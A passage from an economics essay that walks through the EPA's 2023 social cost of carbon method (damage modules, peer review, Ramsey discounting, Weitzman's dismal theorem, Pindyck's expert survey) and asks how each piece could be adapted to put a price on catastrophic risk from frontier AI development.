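| 2020 | Howard and Sterner | $120 | $200 | $370 |
| 2020 | EPA average | $120 | $190 | $340 |
| 2030 | Climate Impact Lab | $140 | $230 | $390 |
| 2030 | GIVE | $150 | $220 | $350 |
| 2030 | Howard and Sterner | $150 | $240 | $420 |
| 2030 | EPA average | $140 | $230 | $380 |

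The highest and lowest estimates from the EPA's 2023 damage modules never differ by more than about 20 percent, whereas in 2010 PAGE's estimate at a 3 percent discount rate was five times FUND's. But the modules' totals agree more closely than their components do. Farm losses are $4 per ton of CO2 in the Climate Impact Lab's module and $103 in GIVE, and the totals are close only because the lab estimates more deaths and also counts lost work.

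Methane is a useful check on the damage modules because it stays in the air for a much shorter time than carbon dioxide, so most of its damage comes early, before the world gets very hot. For a tonne of methane emitted in 2020, at the 2.5 percent discount rate, the estimate is $470 from the Climate Impact Lab's module, $1,600 from GIVE and $1,700 from Howard and Sterner's curve. The highest is more than three times the lowest, which shows that the modules differ in their underlying damage estimates. For carbon dioxide, the lab's lower near-term damage is roughly balanced by its steeper damage at high temperatures.

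Most of the rise from the 2021 interim figure of $51 came from changes other than the damage modules, including the lower discount rate. GIVE's estimate for 2020 fell only from $185 to $152 when its developers replaced the damage modules with the damage function from a 2016 version of DICE and kept everything else the same.

### What the estimate leaves out

The EPA lists far more types of damage that it omits than types that it includes. Its modules contain little or nothing on:

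- storms, floods, wildfires and most other effects of changing rainfall and extreme weather
- infectious disease, malnutrition and other illness that does not come from heat or cold
- war, migration and broken supply chains
- the loss of species and ecosystems, and the acidification of the oceans
- damage in one sector or country that makes damage in another worse
- lasting harm to economic growth, as opposed to a loss in a single year

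The EPA's estimates include only some tipping points, the thresholds beyond which a small extra push causes a large and often irreversible change. FaIR reproduces some of the extra warming from shrinking Arctic sea ice and a slower Atlantic current, because the large models it imitates include them. The sea-level models allow for melting ice sheets. But FaIR leaves out methane escaping from frozen deposits, and the agency is unsure how well it captures thawing permafrost or the death of the Amazon forest. A 2021 study by Simon Dietz and colleagues estimated that adding eight tipping points would raise the expected SCC by about a quarter. The study counts mainly the extra warming, so it treats the loss of the Amazon, for example, as a release of carbon and puts no value on the forest's wildlife.

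The agency admits that not every omission makes its figure too low. Its case for an underestimate is still fairly strong, because the estimate already includes the two most often cited benefits of warming, fewer deaths from cold and faster crop growth from extra carbon dioxide.

For moderate warming, the new modules address Pindyck's complaint that damage functions lack data. They do little to address his complaint that the models cannot estimate a catastrophe, because the EPA removed the only catastrophe term in its sources.

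### The peer review

Seven university economists and climate scientists reviewed the report before it was final. Versar, an EPA contractor, chose them from 60 candidates after taking public comments on a shortlist, according to its *External Letter Peer Review of Technical Support Document* (2023). Their reviews were mostly favourable. Maureen Cropper of the University of Maryland called the report a "huge advance", and Catherine Kling of Cornell called it a "much-needed improvement". Gernot Wagner of Columbia judged it "technically sound", as quoted in *EPA Values for the social cost of greenhouse gases*, a web page that urges officials to use the figures.

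Karen Fisher-Vanden of Pennsylvania State University raised the most probing objections. She thought the omissions could move the estimate in either direction, and that it was "not very satisfactory" to defend each choice by pointing out that the National Academies had recommended it. The EPA (2023) replied in writing that it had expanded its account of what was missing and why the figure was likely to be an underestimate, but this account does not measure the bias.

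She also warned that when modules are separate, a new one has to do exactly the same job as the one it replaces, so a model that captures feedback between, say, damage and economic growth does not fit in any of the four slots. The EPA replied that researchers could later add components to link the modules.

She was also concerned that some of the people who had helped write the National Academies' recommendations then produced the new estimates, and she had read public comments from researchers who felt shut out. One of the reviewers, Chris Forest, also of Pennsylvania State, had served on the Academies' committee. The EPA pointed to its two rounds of public comment on the choice of reviewers and a further round on the draft. Resources for the Future's *Updated Estimates of the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023), a letter strongly supporting the agency, called the new figures the best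 available, but they were built largely on the institute's own model.

Kling objected to the word "conservative", which the draft had used for estimates that were probably too low. She argued that the report should say when something is left out for lack of data, but that deliberately choosing a low value is a mistake, because a cost-benefit analysis needs the average of what people would pay to avoid the harm. The EPA deleted the word and agreed that it should not aim for a lower bound. Her argument would also apply to deliberately choosing a high value for AI risk, which an analyst might be tempted to do for safety's sake.

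Kling also found that the report had too little detail for a careful technical review. The EPA responded by adding a statement that the report was an overview and that the details were in the underlying studies. It did not change its core method between the draft and the final version.

### Projections and a climate model for AI

The first module has a clear counterpart for AI. Instead of emissions, the AI version would project how many large training runs companies will carry out, how big those runs will be, and when each new capability will arrive. Forecasters already make such projections, and they could borrow Resources for the Future's method of asking several experts for ranges, testing them on questions with known answers, and giving more weight to those who do well.

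The test would be less useful than it was for carbon, though. A forecaster might accurately predict next year's spending on chips and still have no special insight into the chance of losing control of an AI system. Economic growth is also harder to project. The carbon version uses historical growth to trim its growth paths, but if AI automated most research, growth could go well outside the historical range. AI development also affects growth directly, while growth pays for more AI development. Leaving out this feedback was a tolerable simplification in the EPA's calculation, but it would be a serious error in an AI one.

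The only AI counterparts to the climate module are speculative models that turn a path of AI development into a path of hazard. Their builders choose the key settings by judgment, with no equivalent of the temperature record that FaIR had to fit. The one relevant observation, that no catastrophe has happened yet, rules out very little. With a hazard of 0.01 a month, for example, the chance of three years without a catastrophe would still be about 70 percent.

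The top of FaIR's range for climate sensitivity is about two and a half times the bottom. The highest of the AI probabilities that Gan cites is 15 times the lowest, though they answer different questions, and no existing measurements could narrow that range.

### No catastrophe to fit

The damage module of the social cost of carbon does not transfer to frontier AI risk. The Climate Impact Lab estimates the effects of heat by comparing hot years with cool ones and rich places with poor ones. An AI catastrophe that killed most of humanity would affect every region at about the same time, so researchers would have no unaffected region to compare with and no second catastrophe to study.

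The EPA removed Howard and Sterner's catastrophe term because the studies behind it rested on neither evidence nor explicit models. This cut some of the upper tail from the carbon estimate, but an estimate for frontier AI would be entirely about extreme outcomes. In a meta-analysis of AI risk, the same standard would exclude nearly everything and put the social cost at zero. Anyone who wants an official AI figure would therefore have to accept weaker evidence than the EPA accepted for carbon, and say so openly.

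The AI calculation is simpler in one respect. Climate economists have to work out how much harm 4 °C of warming does. If an AI catastrophe kills everyone, the number of deaths is the world's population, and only the probability is uncertain. However, there is no accepted way to put a monetary value on a catastrophe in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future.

### Incident reports from 2025 and 2026

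Data do exist on smaller AI harms. The AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development both collect news reports of fraud, accidents and other harm involving AI. Companies also publish cases of misuse. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few. Since January 2026 a California law has required large AI developers to report serious safety incidents to the state, which is due to publish anonymised summaries from 2027.

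With enough of these records, economists could estimate a damage function for AI-assisted fraud or hacking much as GIVE's developers did for crops. They would need to know how much people use the systems as well as how many incidents occur, because incidents may increase simply with usage. News reports also miss many cases and reflect journalists' interests. Researchers in other fields have dealt with similar problems.

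Such a curve is less reliable when extended to a catastrophe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 incidents a year cost at least $1 million each, and that the number of incidents falls as some power of their size. A year's data might place that power between 0.8 and 1.2. An incident costing at least $10 trillion would happen about once in 4,000 years at 0.8, and about once in 2.5 million years at 1.2. Both curves would fit the small incidents about equally well.

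Even that calculation assumes that a catastrophe is a very large version of a common incident, which is doubtful. An AI system permanently escaping human control would differ in kind from a costly fraud, and would require abilities that the systems involved in earlier incidents may have lacked. New models are also released so quickly that last year's incidents may be a poor guide to next year's systems.

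Nuclear regulators use near misses to estimate the risk of a meltdown. When a pump fails at a power station, engineers can calculate how close the plant came to one, because they know which other safeguards would also have had to fail. An AI incident could help researchers estimate how often a safeguard lets a dangerous request through. But they do not agree on the remaining steps between that failure and humans losing control of AI, so they cannot multiply the probabilities together to estimate the overall risk.

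### Valuing the deaths

The value of a statistical life (VSL) carries over almost unchanged, since it applies whether the danger is a heatwave or an AI system. An analyst pricing a single training run would probably face very small risks, which is where the VSL is most reliable. It is less reliable for a risk of 10 or 20 percent, because people who don't have $2 million can't pay that much to avoid a 20 percent chance of death.

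The EPA's adjustment for income, however, would lower the earlier illustration's cost of $80 billion for one training run, which valued every life in the world equally. If average income worldwide is about a quarter of the US level, the EPA's method would cut that to about $20 billion. Nearly all of the cost in an AI estimate would depend on how an agency values deaths, compared with between a half and three quarters in the carbon estimates. A dispute over the VSL that moves the price of carbon by a third could therefore move the price of AI risk by twice as much.

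## Discount rates, in carbon costs and under AI-driven growth

The EPA used a central discount rate of 2 percent in 2023, down from the interagency group's 3 percent. That change can by itself more than double the social cost of carbon, as Pizer and Prest (2025) note in *Circular A-4*. The effect is large because discounting compounds. A $1,000 loss a century from now is worth $138 today at 2 percent a year and $52 at 3 percent. At 7 percent, a rate that US agencies also use, it is worth about $1.

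### The Ramsey rule

The interagency group simply picked constant rates in 2010. The EPA instead used a formula that the British mathematician Frank Ramsey published in 1928:

*r* = *ρ* + *η* × *g*

The discount rate is *r*, and the growth rate of consumption per person is *g*. The pure rate of time preference, *ρ* (rho), measures how much less people value well-being just because it comes later. *η* (eta) measures how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. An extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income if *η* is 1, and a quarter as much if *η* is 2.

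The main reason to discount is that people in 2100 will probably be richer than people are now, so losing $1,000 will hurt them less. For its central 2 percent rate, the EPA used a *ρ* of 0.20 percent and an *η* of 1.24. If consumption grows by 1.5 percent a year, the formula gives 0.20 + 1.24 × 1.5, or 2.06 percent, and about nine tenths of that comes from growth.

Nobody knows how fast the world economy will grow over the next few centuries, and this uncertainty lowers the effective discount rate in the long run. Suppose that growth is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2.5 percent a year. With the EPA's parameters, the discount rate is 0.82 percent in the slow world and 3.30 percent in the fast one. A $1,000 loss a century from now is worth $442 today in the slow world and $39 in the fast one, an average of $240. A single rate of 2.06 percent, halfway between the two, would give $130.

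The $240 corresponds to a rate of about 1.4 percent. Over ten years the same calculation gives nearly 2 percent. The effective rate is lower over longer periods because the fast world contributes a shrinking share of the average, until the slow world accounts for almost all of it.

The EPA chose its values of *ρ* and *η* so that the effective rate would average 2 percent over the first ten years and then decline about as fast as historical interest rates suggest. It discounts each of its 10,000 random draws using that draw's own growth path, after subtracting climate damage, rather than applying the declining rate directly. A loss therefore counts for more in a future where people are poor. In a few draws the world gets poorer and the discount rate is negative.

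### Circular A-4, revised and reinstated

In Circular A-4, OMB tells agencies how to do cost-benefit analysis. The 2003 version set two discount rates. The lower, 3 percent, was the average inflation-adjusted return on ten-year Treasury bonds from 1973 to 2002. The higher, 7 percent, was an estimate of what private investment earns.

Returns on Treasury bonds then fell, to an average of 0.2 percent in the decade to 2020. OMB proposed a rate of 1.7 percent in April 2023 and settled on 2.0 percent in November, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. The extra 0.3 points came from a change in the measure of inflation, as OMB's *Default Social Rate of Time Preference Estimates* (2023) shows. The new schedule kept the rate at 2 percent through 2079 and then lowered it in steps to 1.1 percent by 2164, because OMB thought uncertainty would lower the long-run rate.

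The revision dropped the 7 percent rate. Analysts would instead convert any investment that a rule displaced into the consumption it would have produced, then discount everything at the same low rate.

Some of OMB's outside reviewers had concerns about using a single discount rate. *Ignored Peer Consensus on A-4* (Blomquist 2024) quotes Joseph Aldy, who thought a lower rate was reasonable but worried about having only one. Cary Coglianese warned that a single rate would give "a false sense of precision". Blomquist, also a reviewer, wanted at least one alternative because many people face interest rates far above 1.7 percent.

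The 2 percent rate applied to new proposed rules for less than a year, starting in March 2024. On January 31, 2025, Trump signed the executive order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), ordering OMB to revoke the revised circular and bring back the 2003 version. In April, OMB's director also restored the 1992 text of a companion circular on federal programs, in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025).

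The EPA then changed the discount rate in COBRA, its tool for estimating the health benefits of cleaner air, and removed a link to the 2 percent guidance, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. Agencies must again use both 3 and 7 percent. OIRA, the White House office that reviews regulations, uses only 7 percent for its running total of savings from deregulation, according to its *Accounting Methods under Executive Order 14192*. At that rate, a cost of $200 million a year forever has a present value of $2.9 billion, compared with $10 billion at 2 percent.

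OIRA reasonably argues that the choice of discount rate hardly matters when it compares one rule's costs with another's savings, since either may come earlier. It adds that the rate matters more within a single rule, where the benefits rarely come before the costs. An official estimate of the social cost of AI risk would be used in analyses of single rules, and neither rate permitted under the current circular depends on how fast the economy is growing.

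### Market rates and ethical choices

Economists disagree about where the numbers in the Ramsey rule should come from. The EPA took them from markets. Treasury bonds are close to riskless, so their return reflects how people trade money now against money later. That return averaged between 1.55 and 1.98 percent from 1991 to 2020, depending on the measure of expected inflation, and between 2.12 and 2.80 percent from 1973 to 2020. The EPA's three starting rates cover most of the range across both periods. One argument for using market returns is that a government that ignores them may fund projects that leave future people worse off than investing the money would have.

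The main objection is that bond rates don't reflect the preferences of future people, who can't buy bonds today. A saver who accepts a 2 percent return is planning for her own old age, not deciding how much people in the 23rd century matter. Nicholas Stern, who led a 2006 review of climate change for the British government, saw no good reason to count people's welfare for less because they are born later. He set *ρ* at 0.1 percent rather than zero only because humanity might not survive. Karp and Tsur point out that the controversy that followed was largely about such parameters. Critics replied that a *ρ* near zero, combined with an *η* near 1, implies that people today should save an absurdly large share of their income.

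The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, agreed that the choice is ethical but thought this made OMB's number arbitrary. Its *Comments to the Office of Management and Budget* compared the choice to "drawing a number out of a hat". This goes too far, because different kinds of evidence point to similar rates. Prices of very long housing leases in Britain and Singapore imply a rate of at most 2.6 percent for safe investments, and three surveys of economists each found a median of 2 percent. The two camps are also closer than they were in 2006, since the EPA's market-based *ρ* of 0.20 percent is not far from Stern's 0.1.

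Even an agreed interest rate would not settle the value of avoiding a catastrophe. *On the Value of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Bommier, Lanz and Zuber, 2013) compares two models of people's preferences. The usual model adds up discounted welfare, while the other makes people averse to risks to their welfare as a whole. Both can explain the same economy at the same interest rate, but when they include a chance of collapse that grows with pollution, the risk-averse model implies a much stricter policy.

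The EPA has a similar problem, because its *η* has to represent both how people spread consumption over time and how much they dislike risk. Some studies of risk aversion suggest values between 2 and 10, so the agency thinks its figure probably understates the value of reducing climate risk.

### A loss 30 years ahead

Jones's work on AI uses 10 percent a year as the growth rate that advanced AI might bring if nothing goes wrong. At that rate, income would double about every seven years and reach 17 times its starting level after 30. The table applies all three of the EPA's parameter sets to a fixed loss of $1,000 that occurs 30 years from now.

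| EPA starting rate | *ρ* | *η* | Rate at 1.5% growth | Present value | Rate at 10% growth | Present value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 0.01% | 1.02 | 1.54% | $632 | 10.21% | $54 |
| 2% | 0.20% | 1.24 | 2.06% | $542 | 12.60% | $28 |
| 2.5% | 0.46% | 1.42 | 2.59% | $464 | 14.66% | $17 |

With the central parameters, fast growth makes the loss look 19 times smaller. But the EPA fitted these parameters to projections in which growth usually stays below 2 percent, so using them at 10 percent is a large extrapolation. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) notes that economic growth can take different forms. If AI mostly brought new kinds of goods, such as cures for diseases, an extra dollar might keep more of its value for a rich person than it does now. That would lower *η*, and therefore the discount rate.

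The VSL is also higher for richer people. If it rises in proportion to income, a death after 30 years of 10 percent annual growth costs 17 times as many dollars as a death today. Discounted at 12.6 percent, that death still counts for half as much as one today, compared with 85 percent under 1.5 percent growth and its lower discount rate.

Fast growth therefore matters much less for deaths than for damage to property. An analyst who raised the discount rate to allow for an AI boom, but left the value of a life at $10 million, would understate the cost of deaths 30 years from now by a factor of 17.

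### When the boom and the catastrophe have the same cause

Climate economists already have to consider whether damage tends to be high when incomes are high, a relationship they call the climate beta. A constant discount rate overstates the social cost of carbon if warming does most harm in rich futures and understates it if warming does most harm in poor ones. The EPA avoids this problem by discounting each simulated future at its own rate.

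The relationship would probably be much stronger for AI, since the same systems could cause both the growth and the catastrophe. Suppose there is an even chance that growth will be 1.5 or 10 percent. The average of the two discount rates is 7.3 percent, and a $1,000 loss in 30 years is worth $120 at that rate. But none of the following cases gives $120:

- If the loss is equally likely in either world, it is worth $285, the average of the two present values.
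- If it can happen only in the boom, it is worth $28.
- If the catastrophe comes after a boom and leaves the survivors with half of today's income, each $1,000 they lose is worth about $2,200 now, because they are poorer than people today and the discount rate is negative.

*Rare Disasters, Tail-Hedged Investments, and Risk-Adjusted Discount Rates* gives a related result for projects that pay off in a catastrophe. An analyst evaluating them should average discount factors (the share of its value that a future dollar keeps) instead of discount rates. The effective rate then falls over time toward the rate on a riskless investment. Some AI safety spending may belong in this category, such as a backup system that keeps food and power running after a collapse.

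The formula can't be applied to extinction, because nobody is left to have an income. The analyst has to value the lost lives directly, as of the moment before the catastrophe.

### People alive now and people not yet born

Faster growth from AI only slightly reduces the present value of a loss that is a few years away. If the value of a life keeps pace with income, a death five years from now counts for 97 percent as much as a death today under 1.5 percent growth, and 89 percent under 10 percent growth. The discount rate has a much larger effect on the value of the lives that later generations would have lived.

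The next table shows the effect for a catastrophe that kills everyone today, in discounted years of life lost per person alive today. The table assumes that each person has 40 years left, that the population would otherwise have stayed constant forever, and that every year of life is equally good. Only *ρ* matters because the table counts years of life, not dollars.

| *ρ* | Lost by people alive now | Lost by people not yet born |
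|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 39 | 961 |
| 0.2% | 38 | 462 |
| 1% | 33 | 67 |
| 2% | 28 | 22 |

Cutting *ρ* from 2 to 0.1 percent raises the loss to living people by about two fifths, and the loss to later generations more than fortyfold. At the EPA's 0.2 percent, counting later generations would multiply the total by 13. In the earlier illustration, the cost of one training run would then rise from $80 billion, which counts only people alive today, to about $1 trillion. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, discounts at about 1 percent a year and leaves future generations out of his main estimate.

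The EPA counts harm to people who will live as late as 2300, but this does not settle whether to value lives that extinction would prevent. Warming harms people who will exist in any case, whereas extinction would prevent them from being born, a loss the SCC has never had to value. An agency could count every future victim of a heatwave and still reasonably give no value to lives that never begin.

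The discount rate also affects how much welfare is lost by waiting. A forum post that extends Jones's earlier paper, *'The AI Dilemma'*, considers a six-month pause before companies deploy an AI that raises growth to 30 percent a year and carries a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction. The pause lowers that risk to either 0.95 or 0.9 percent. It improved welfare only if extra income kept much of its value as people got richer and either the discount rate was low or the risk fell to 0.9 percent. In the other cases, the welfare lost by delaying growth outweighed the gain from added safety.

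### Extinction risk inside the discount rate

Stern's 0.1 percent was an allowance for extinction. If the extinction hazard is *δ* a year, the chance that humanity survives *t* years is e^(−*δt*). This probability multiplies the discount factor as impatience does, so the analyst can add *δ* to *ρ*. At 0.1 percent a year, humanity has about a 90 percent chance of surviving a century.

That works when the danger comes from asteroids, which carbon policy does not affect, but it becomes circular when the danger comes from the activity being priced. Tsur and Zemel (2008), in *Endogenous discounting and climate policy*, studied abrupt climate change, whose hazard depends on emissions. The hazard raises the discount rate, and policy changes the hazard, so the rate depends on the policy.

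For AI, a higher overall risk would make each additional increase in risk look less harmful. If nobody is impatient and other dangers carry a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, humanity can expect 1,000 more years. Samotsvety's 25 percent chance of an AI takeover by 2100, treated as extinction and spread evenly, adds about 0.39 percent a year. If the combined hazard lasted forever, the expected future would shrink to about 205 years. A training run that adds one percentage point to the chance of extinction today would then shorten the expected future by about 2 years instead of 10.

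This is partly correct, because a run that destroys humanity now takes away less if AI would probably destroy it within a few centuries anyway. But the calculation assumes that the hazard will last forever and nobody can change it. If the hazard ended in 2100, the expected future would be about 760 years, and the training run would shorten it by nearly 8 years.

A price based on small changes also understates the value of eliminating a hazard completely. If every reduction in a permanent AI hazard added years at the same rate as the first small ones, eliminating it would add about 160 years. It would actually add about 795, because each reduction makes the next one more valuable. Tsur and Zemel reached a similar conclusion for climate, that emissions should stop entirely at some finite date so that the risk eventually disappears. A competitive market would not stop emissions entirely, because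 each firm takes the hazard as given.

An analyst can avoid some of this by leaving AI risk out of the discount rate. The model would calculate the probability of survival for each year, with and without the extra unit of development, and *ρ* would cover only impatience and unrelated dangers.

This is harder if the rate comes from markets, because market rates may already reflect some fear of AI. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists fear of human extinction as one possible reason people discount the future. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, showed that under standard theory either a boom or a threat of extinction would raise interest rates. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who doubt they will be alive. *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) explains that the effect would reach even assets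 with no direct connection to AI, such as Treasury bonds.

In an earlier forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish observed that interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that markets either did not expect transformative AI for decades or were badly wrong about how soon it would come. If investors came to fear AI, bond yields would rise, and an agency that followed the EPA's method would put a lower price on AI risk. OMB's use of a 30-year average in 2023 would have delayed this effect without preventing it.

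## Pricing climate catastrophe without a damage function

The choice of discount rate may hardly matter if a small chance of ruin dominates the calculation. Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, made that case in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), which other climate economists soon disputed. He proved what he called the dismal theorem, which holds that under certain assumptions, the expected loss from an uncertain catastrophe has no upper limit and a cost-benefit analysis can't produce an answer.

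Weitzman started from climate sensitivity, the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would eventually cause. From 22 published studies, he took a 5 percent chance that it exceeds 7 °C and a 1 percent chance that it exceeds 10 °C. He then allowed for the greenhouse gases that warming soils would release, and rounded the results to a 5 percent chance of more than 10 °C of warming and a 1 percent chance of more than 20 °C. He admitted that these were very crude guesses. Nobody has observed a world 20 °C warmer, and more data about moderate warming would improve the guesses only slowly.

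### The dismal theorem

Weitzman's model has only two dates, the present and a time about two centuries from now. It makes three main assumptions:

- The value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. If *η* in the Ramsey rule is 2, a tenfold fall in consumption makes an extra dollar worth 100 times as much.
- People don't know how widely future consumption could vary. They estimate the spread from a limited number of observations, and their starting beliefs don't rule out any value.
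- Nothing stops consumption from falling arbitrarily close to zero.

If people knew the spread of future consumption, its logarithm could follow a bell curve, which has thin tails. As losses grew, their probability would then fall faster than the value of an extra dollar rose, so the expected value of that dollar would be finite. But people who have to estimate the spread must average over many possible bell curves, a few of them very wide. The average has a fat tail, in which the probability of extreme outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially.

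The spread in the model applies to the logarithm of consumption, so doubling it turns a fall to one tenth of today's level into a fall to one hundredth, and doubling it again gives one ten-thousandth. The table uses an *η* of 2 and invented probabilities that drop a thousandfold with each doubling.

| Future consumption, relative to today | Value of an extra dollar, relative to today | Probability | Probability × value |
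|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 |
| 1/100 | 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 |
| 1/10,000 | 100 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |
| 1/100 million | 10 million billion | 1 in 100 billion | 100,000 |

The last column falls at first and then rises very steeply. More evidence would make the wide spreads less likely, but this would only delay the rise. If each doubling were a million times less likely than the one before, the last column would fall to a millionth by the third row and still reach a million in the fifth.

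The sum of the last column roughly estimates how much people would give up today for one guaranteed extra unit of consumption in the future. If the losses have no limit, the sum is infinite. Taken literally, this means people should give up almost everything they have now to protect the future from a very unlikely disaster.

### A floor under consumption

Weitzman didn't expect anyone to act on an infinite number. He made the answer finite by setting a floor under consumption, *D*, below which people die. To choose the floor, he used a parameter, *λ* (lambda), which works like the value of a statistical life (VSL) but expresses it as a multiple of consumption per person:

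*D* = [1 + (*η* − 1) × *λ*]^(−1/(*η* − 1))

With an *η* of 2, a *λ* of 100 puts the floor at about 1 percent of today's consumption, and a *λ* of 1,000 puts it at 0.1 percent. Weitzman thought 100 roughly matched the usual estimates of the value of a single human life. He suspected the right *λ* for the survival of civilization was much higher, but he had no way to measure it.

His equations also give the share of consumption that people would pay to remove a probability *p* of a catastrophe that kills them. When *η* is 2, the share is *pλ* / (1 + *pλ*).

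| *λ* | Share paid to remove a 0.5% risk | Share paid to remove a 1-in-a-million risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 83% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 1% |

The floor matters most for small risks. Raising *λ* tenfold makes removing the one-in-a-million risk worth almost ten times as much, while the payment to remove the larger risk approaches everything people have. A charge on a single AI training run would probably be based on a small risk, so it would depend heavily on a value that Weitzman said nobody could know with confidence.

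Modellers sometimes set limits like this for computational reasons. Cai (2025), in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, describes a version of DICE with random economic shocks. Its developers replaced the shocks' unbounded distributions with bounded ones to keep the expected values finite.

### Replies from Nordhaus and Pindyck

William Nordhaus, who built DICE, objected to what the theorem implies about behaviour. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he imagines a killer asteroid that engineers could deflect for $10 trillion. Under Weitzman's assumptions, without a floor, people should pay that sum however unlikely the collision, even at a probability of 1 divided by a number with a million zeros. No society behaves like this, and Nordhaus concluded that extreme poverty must be very bad but not infinitely bad.

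He also checked whether real disasters have tails fat enough for the theorem to apply. He simplified the mathematics by assuming that deep falls in consumption become rarer at a fixed power of their size. Expected losses then become infinite only if *η* is greater than that power plus one. He looked for large falls in output per person within ten-year periods, using data on 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. The power was about 4.2 for falls of more than 15 percent and about 2.4 for falls of more than 70 percent. Even with the lower power, *η* would have to be above 3.4 for expected losses to be infinite, and Weitzman used 2.

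This is good evidence about wars and collapses in commodity prices. It is weaker evidence about a global catastrophe, because every country in the sample could still trade with, borrow from or send refugees to a functioning world.

Nordhaus's more useful point is that Weitzman's proof includes only the state of the world, with no policy choice. A decision depends on the difference an action makes, which can be small or finite even when the total loss is infinite. If no rocket could stop the largest asteroids, for example, the danger from them should not affect spending on rockets. The social cost of carbon is also a difference, between a model run with an extra tonne and one without it. An AI estimate would need to show how much an extra unit of development changes the chance of the worst outcomes, not just that those outcomes are possible.

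Robert Pindyck replied in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011) that it makes little sense to put an unlimited value on an extra dollar. Once an economist limits that value, the expected loss is finite however fat the tail is. He added that a thin-tailed distribution can justify more spending than a fat-tailed one, because it may put more probability on losses that are severe but not extreme.

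Weitzman had expected this reply. He wrote in 2009 that the infinity is easy to remove, but that the result is a large number whose size depends on where the economist sets the limit. Weitzman (2011) added that he was much more committed to his basic ideas than to the technical details. His critics were right that the infinity comes from an unrealistic assumption about people whose consumption is near zero. But neither of them showed where the limit should be, and an official estimate would have to defend a specific limit.

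### Pindyck's survey of experts

A climate model can include a catastrophe by giving it a hazard rate that rises with temperature. Cai reports that when he and two colleagues did this for five tipping points that can trigger one another, the initial social cost of carbon rose nearly eightfold. Passing one of the five can raise the social cost abruptly if it makes the others more likely. In a version with only one tipping point, the social cost drops sharply once the world has passed it, because it is too late to prevent it. The modellers still had to choose the hazard rates and the eventual damage.

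Pindyck wanted to avoid the models altogether. In *The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited* (2019), he asked hundreds of economists and climate scientists who had published on climate change for their opinions. He asked them for two main things:

- the probability that climate change will reduce world GDP by various amounts, including 20 percent or more
- how much the world would have to cut emissions to avert a loss of 20 percent or more

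He didn't ask them what would cause the losses. An expert could be thinking of crop failure, flooding or war, and didn't have to describe a damage function. The respondents also rated their confidence in their answers. Pindyck then calculated an average social cost of carbon:

Average SCC = (present value of the GDP loss averted) / (total tonnes of emissions cut)

This average differs from the usual SCC, which measures the harm from one more tonne. The two are equal only if every tonne in the cut does the same harm. Pindyck thought the average was a better guide to long-term policy.

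The survey gave an average SCC of $200 a tonne or more, with large differences between experts. When Pindyck trimmed the outliers and kept only the experts who were confident in their answers, the average fell by half or more, to between $80 and $100. This was still well above the US government's model-based estimates at the time.

Part of this sensitivity comes from dividing one uncertain answer by another. Suppose two experts agree that cutting emissions would avert a $50 trillion loss, but one thinks this would take a cut of 1,000 billion tonnes and the other thinks 100 billion. Their estimates are $50 and $500 a tonne, which average $275. Dividing the sum of the two losses by the sum of the two cuts gives only $91, and neither method is obviously wrong.

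Surveys also don't show the reasoning behind the answers. Economists who can't agree on a damage function may have similar disagreements when they answer a survey. Still, Pindyck's method makes it clear that the number summarizes opinions, which can be hard to see in the output of a complicated model.

### An AI version of the survey

The same approach would give an average social cost of frontier AI risk:

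Average social cost = (*P*₀ − *P*₁) × *L* / *X*

Here *P*₀ is the probability of catastrophe if development continues on its present course, and *P*₁ is the probability if companies do less of it. *L* is the loss if the catastrophe happens, and *X* is the amount of development they give up. A survey would need to ask two questions:

1. How likely is a catastrophe by a given date if frontier AI development continues on its present course?
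2. How much less development would there have to be to reduce that probability to a stated lower level?

Suppose experts put the risk that frontier AI kills everyone at 5 percent, and say that cancelling 1,000 large training runs would reduce it to 1 percent. If each death costs $10 million, the loss of everyone alive would cost $80 quadrillion, and the average cost per run is $3.2 trillion. If experts thought the same reduction would require cancelling 10,000 runs, the average would be $320 billion.

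The VSL is also hard to apply to a risk this large. With a *λ* of 100, multiplying the VSL by a 4 percent risk of death values removing that risk at four years' consumption, while Weitzman's formula values it at 80 percent of one year's consumption.

### What AI researchers have been asked

Several surveys have asked something close to the first question. The largest is by Katja Grace and colleagues, who questioned 2,778 researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The researchers had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Grace's team gave different versions of the question to different groups:

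| What respondents gave a probability for | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| The same outcome, within the next 100 years | 5% |
| The same outcome, because humans can't control advanced AI systems | 10% |

Extinction or disempowerment through loss of control of AI can't be more likely than extinction or disempowerment from AI in general. Yet the median estimate for it was twice as high, probably because mentioning loss of control made respondents think about it. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The question also combines extinction with disempowerment, and an analyst would have to value the two differently.

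The Forecasting Research Institute got lower estimates from a 2022 tournament of subject experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on other questions. The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. The two groups exchanged arguments for months, but their estimates did not move much closer together.

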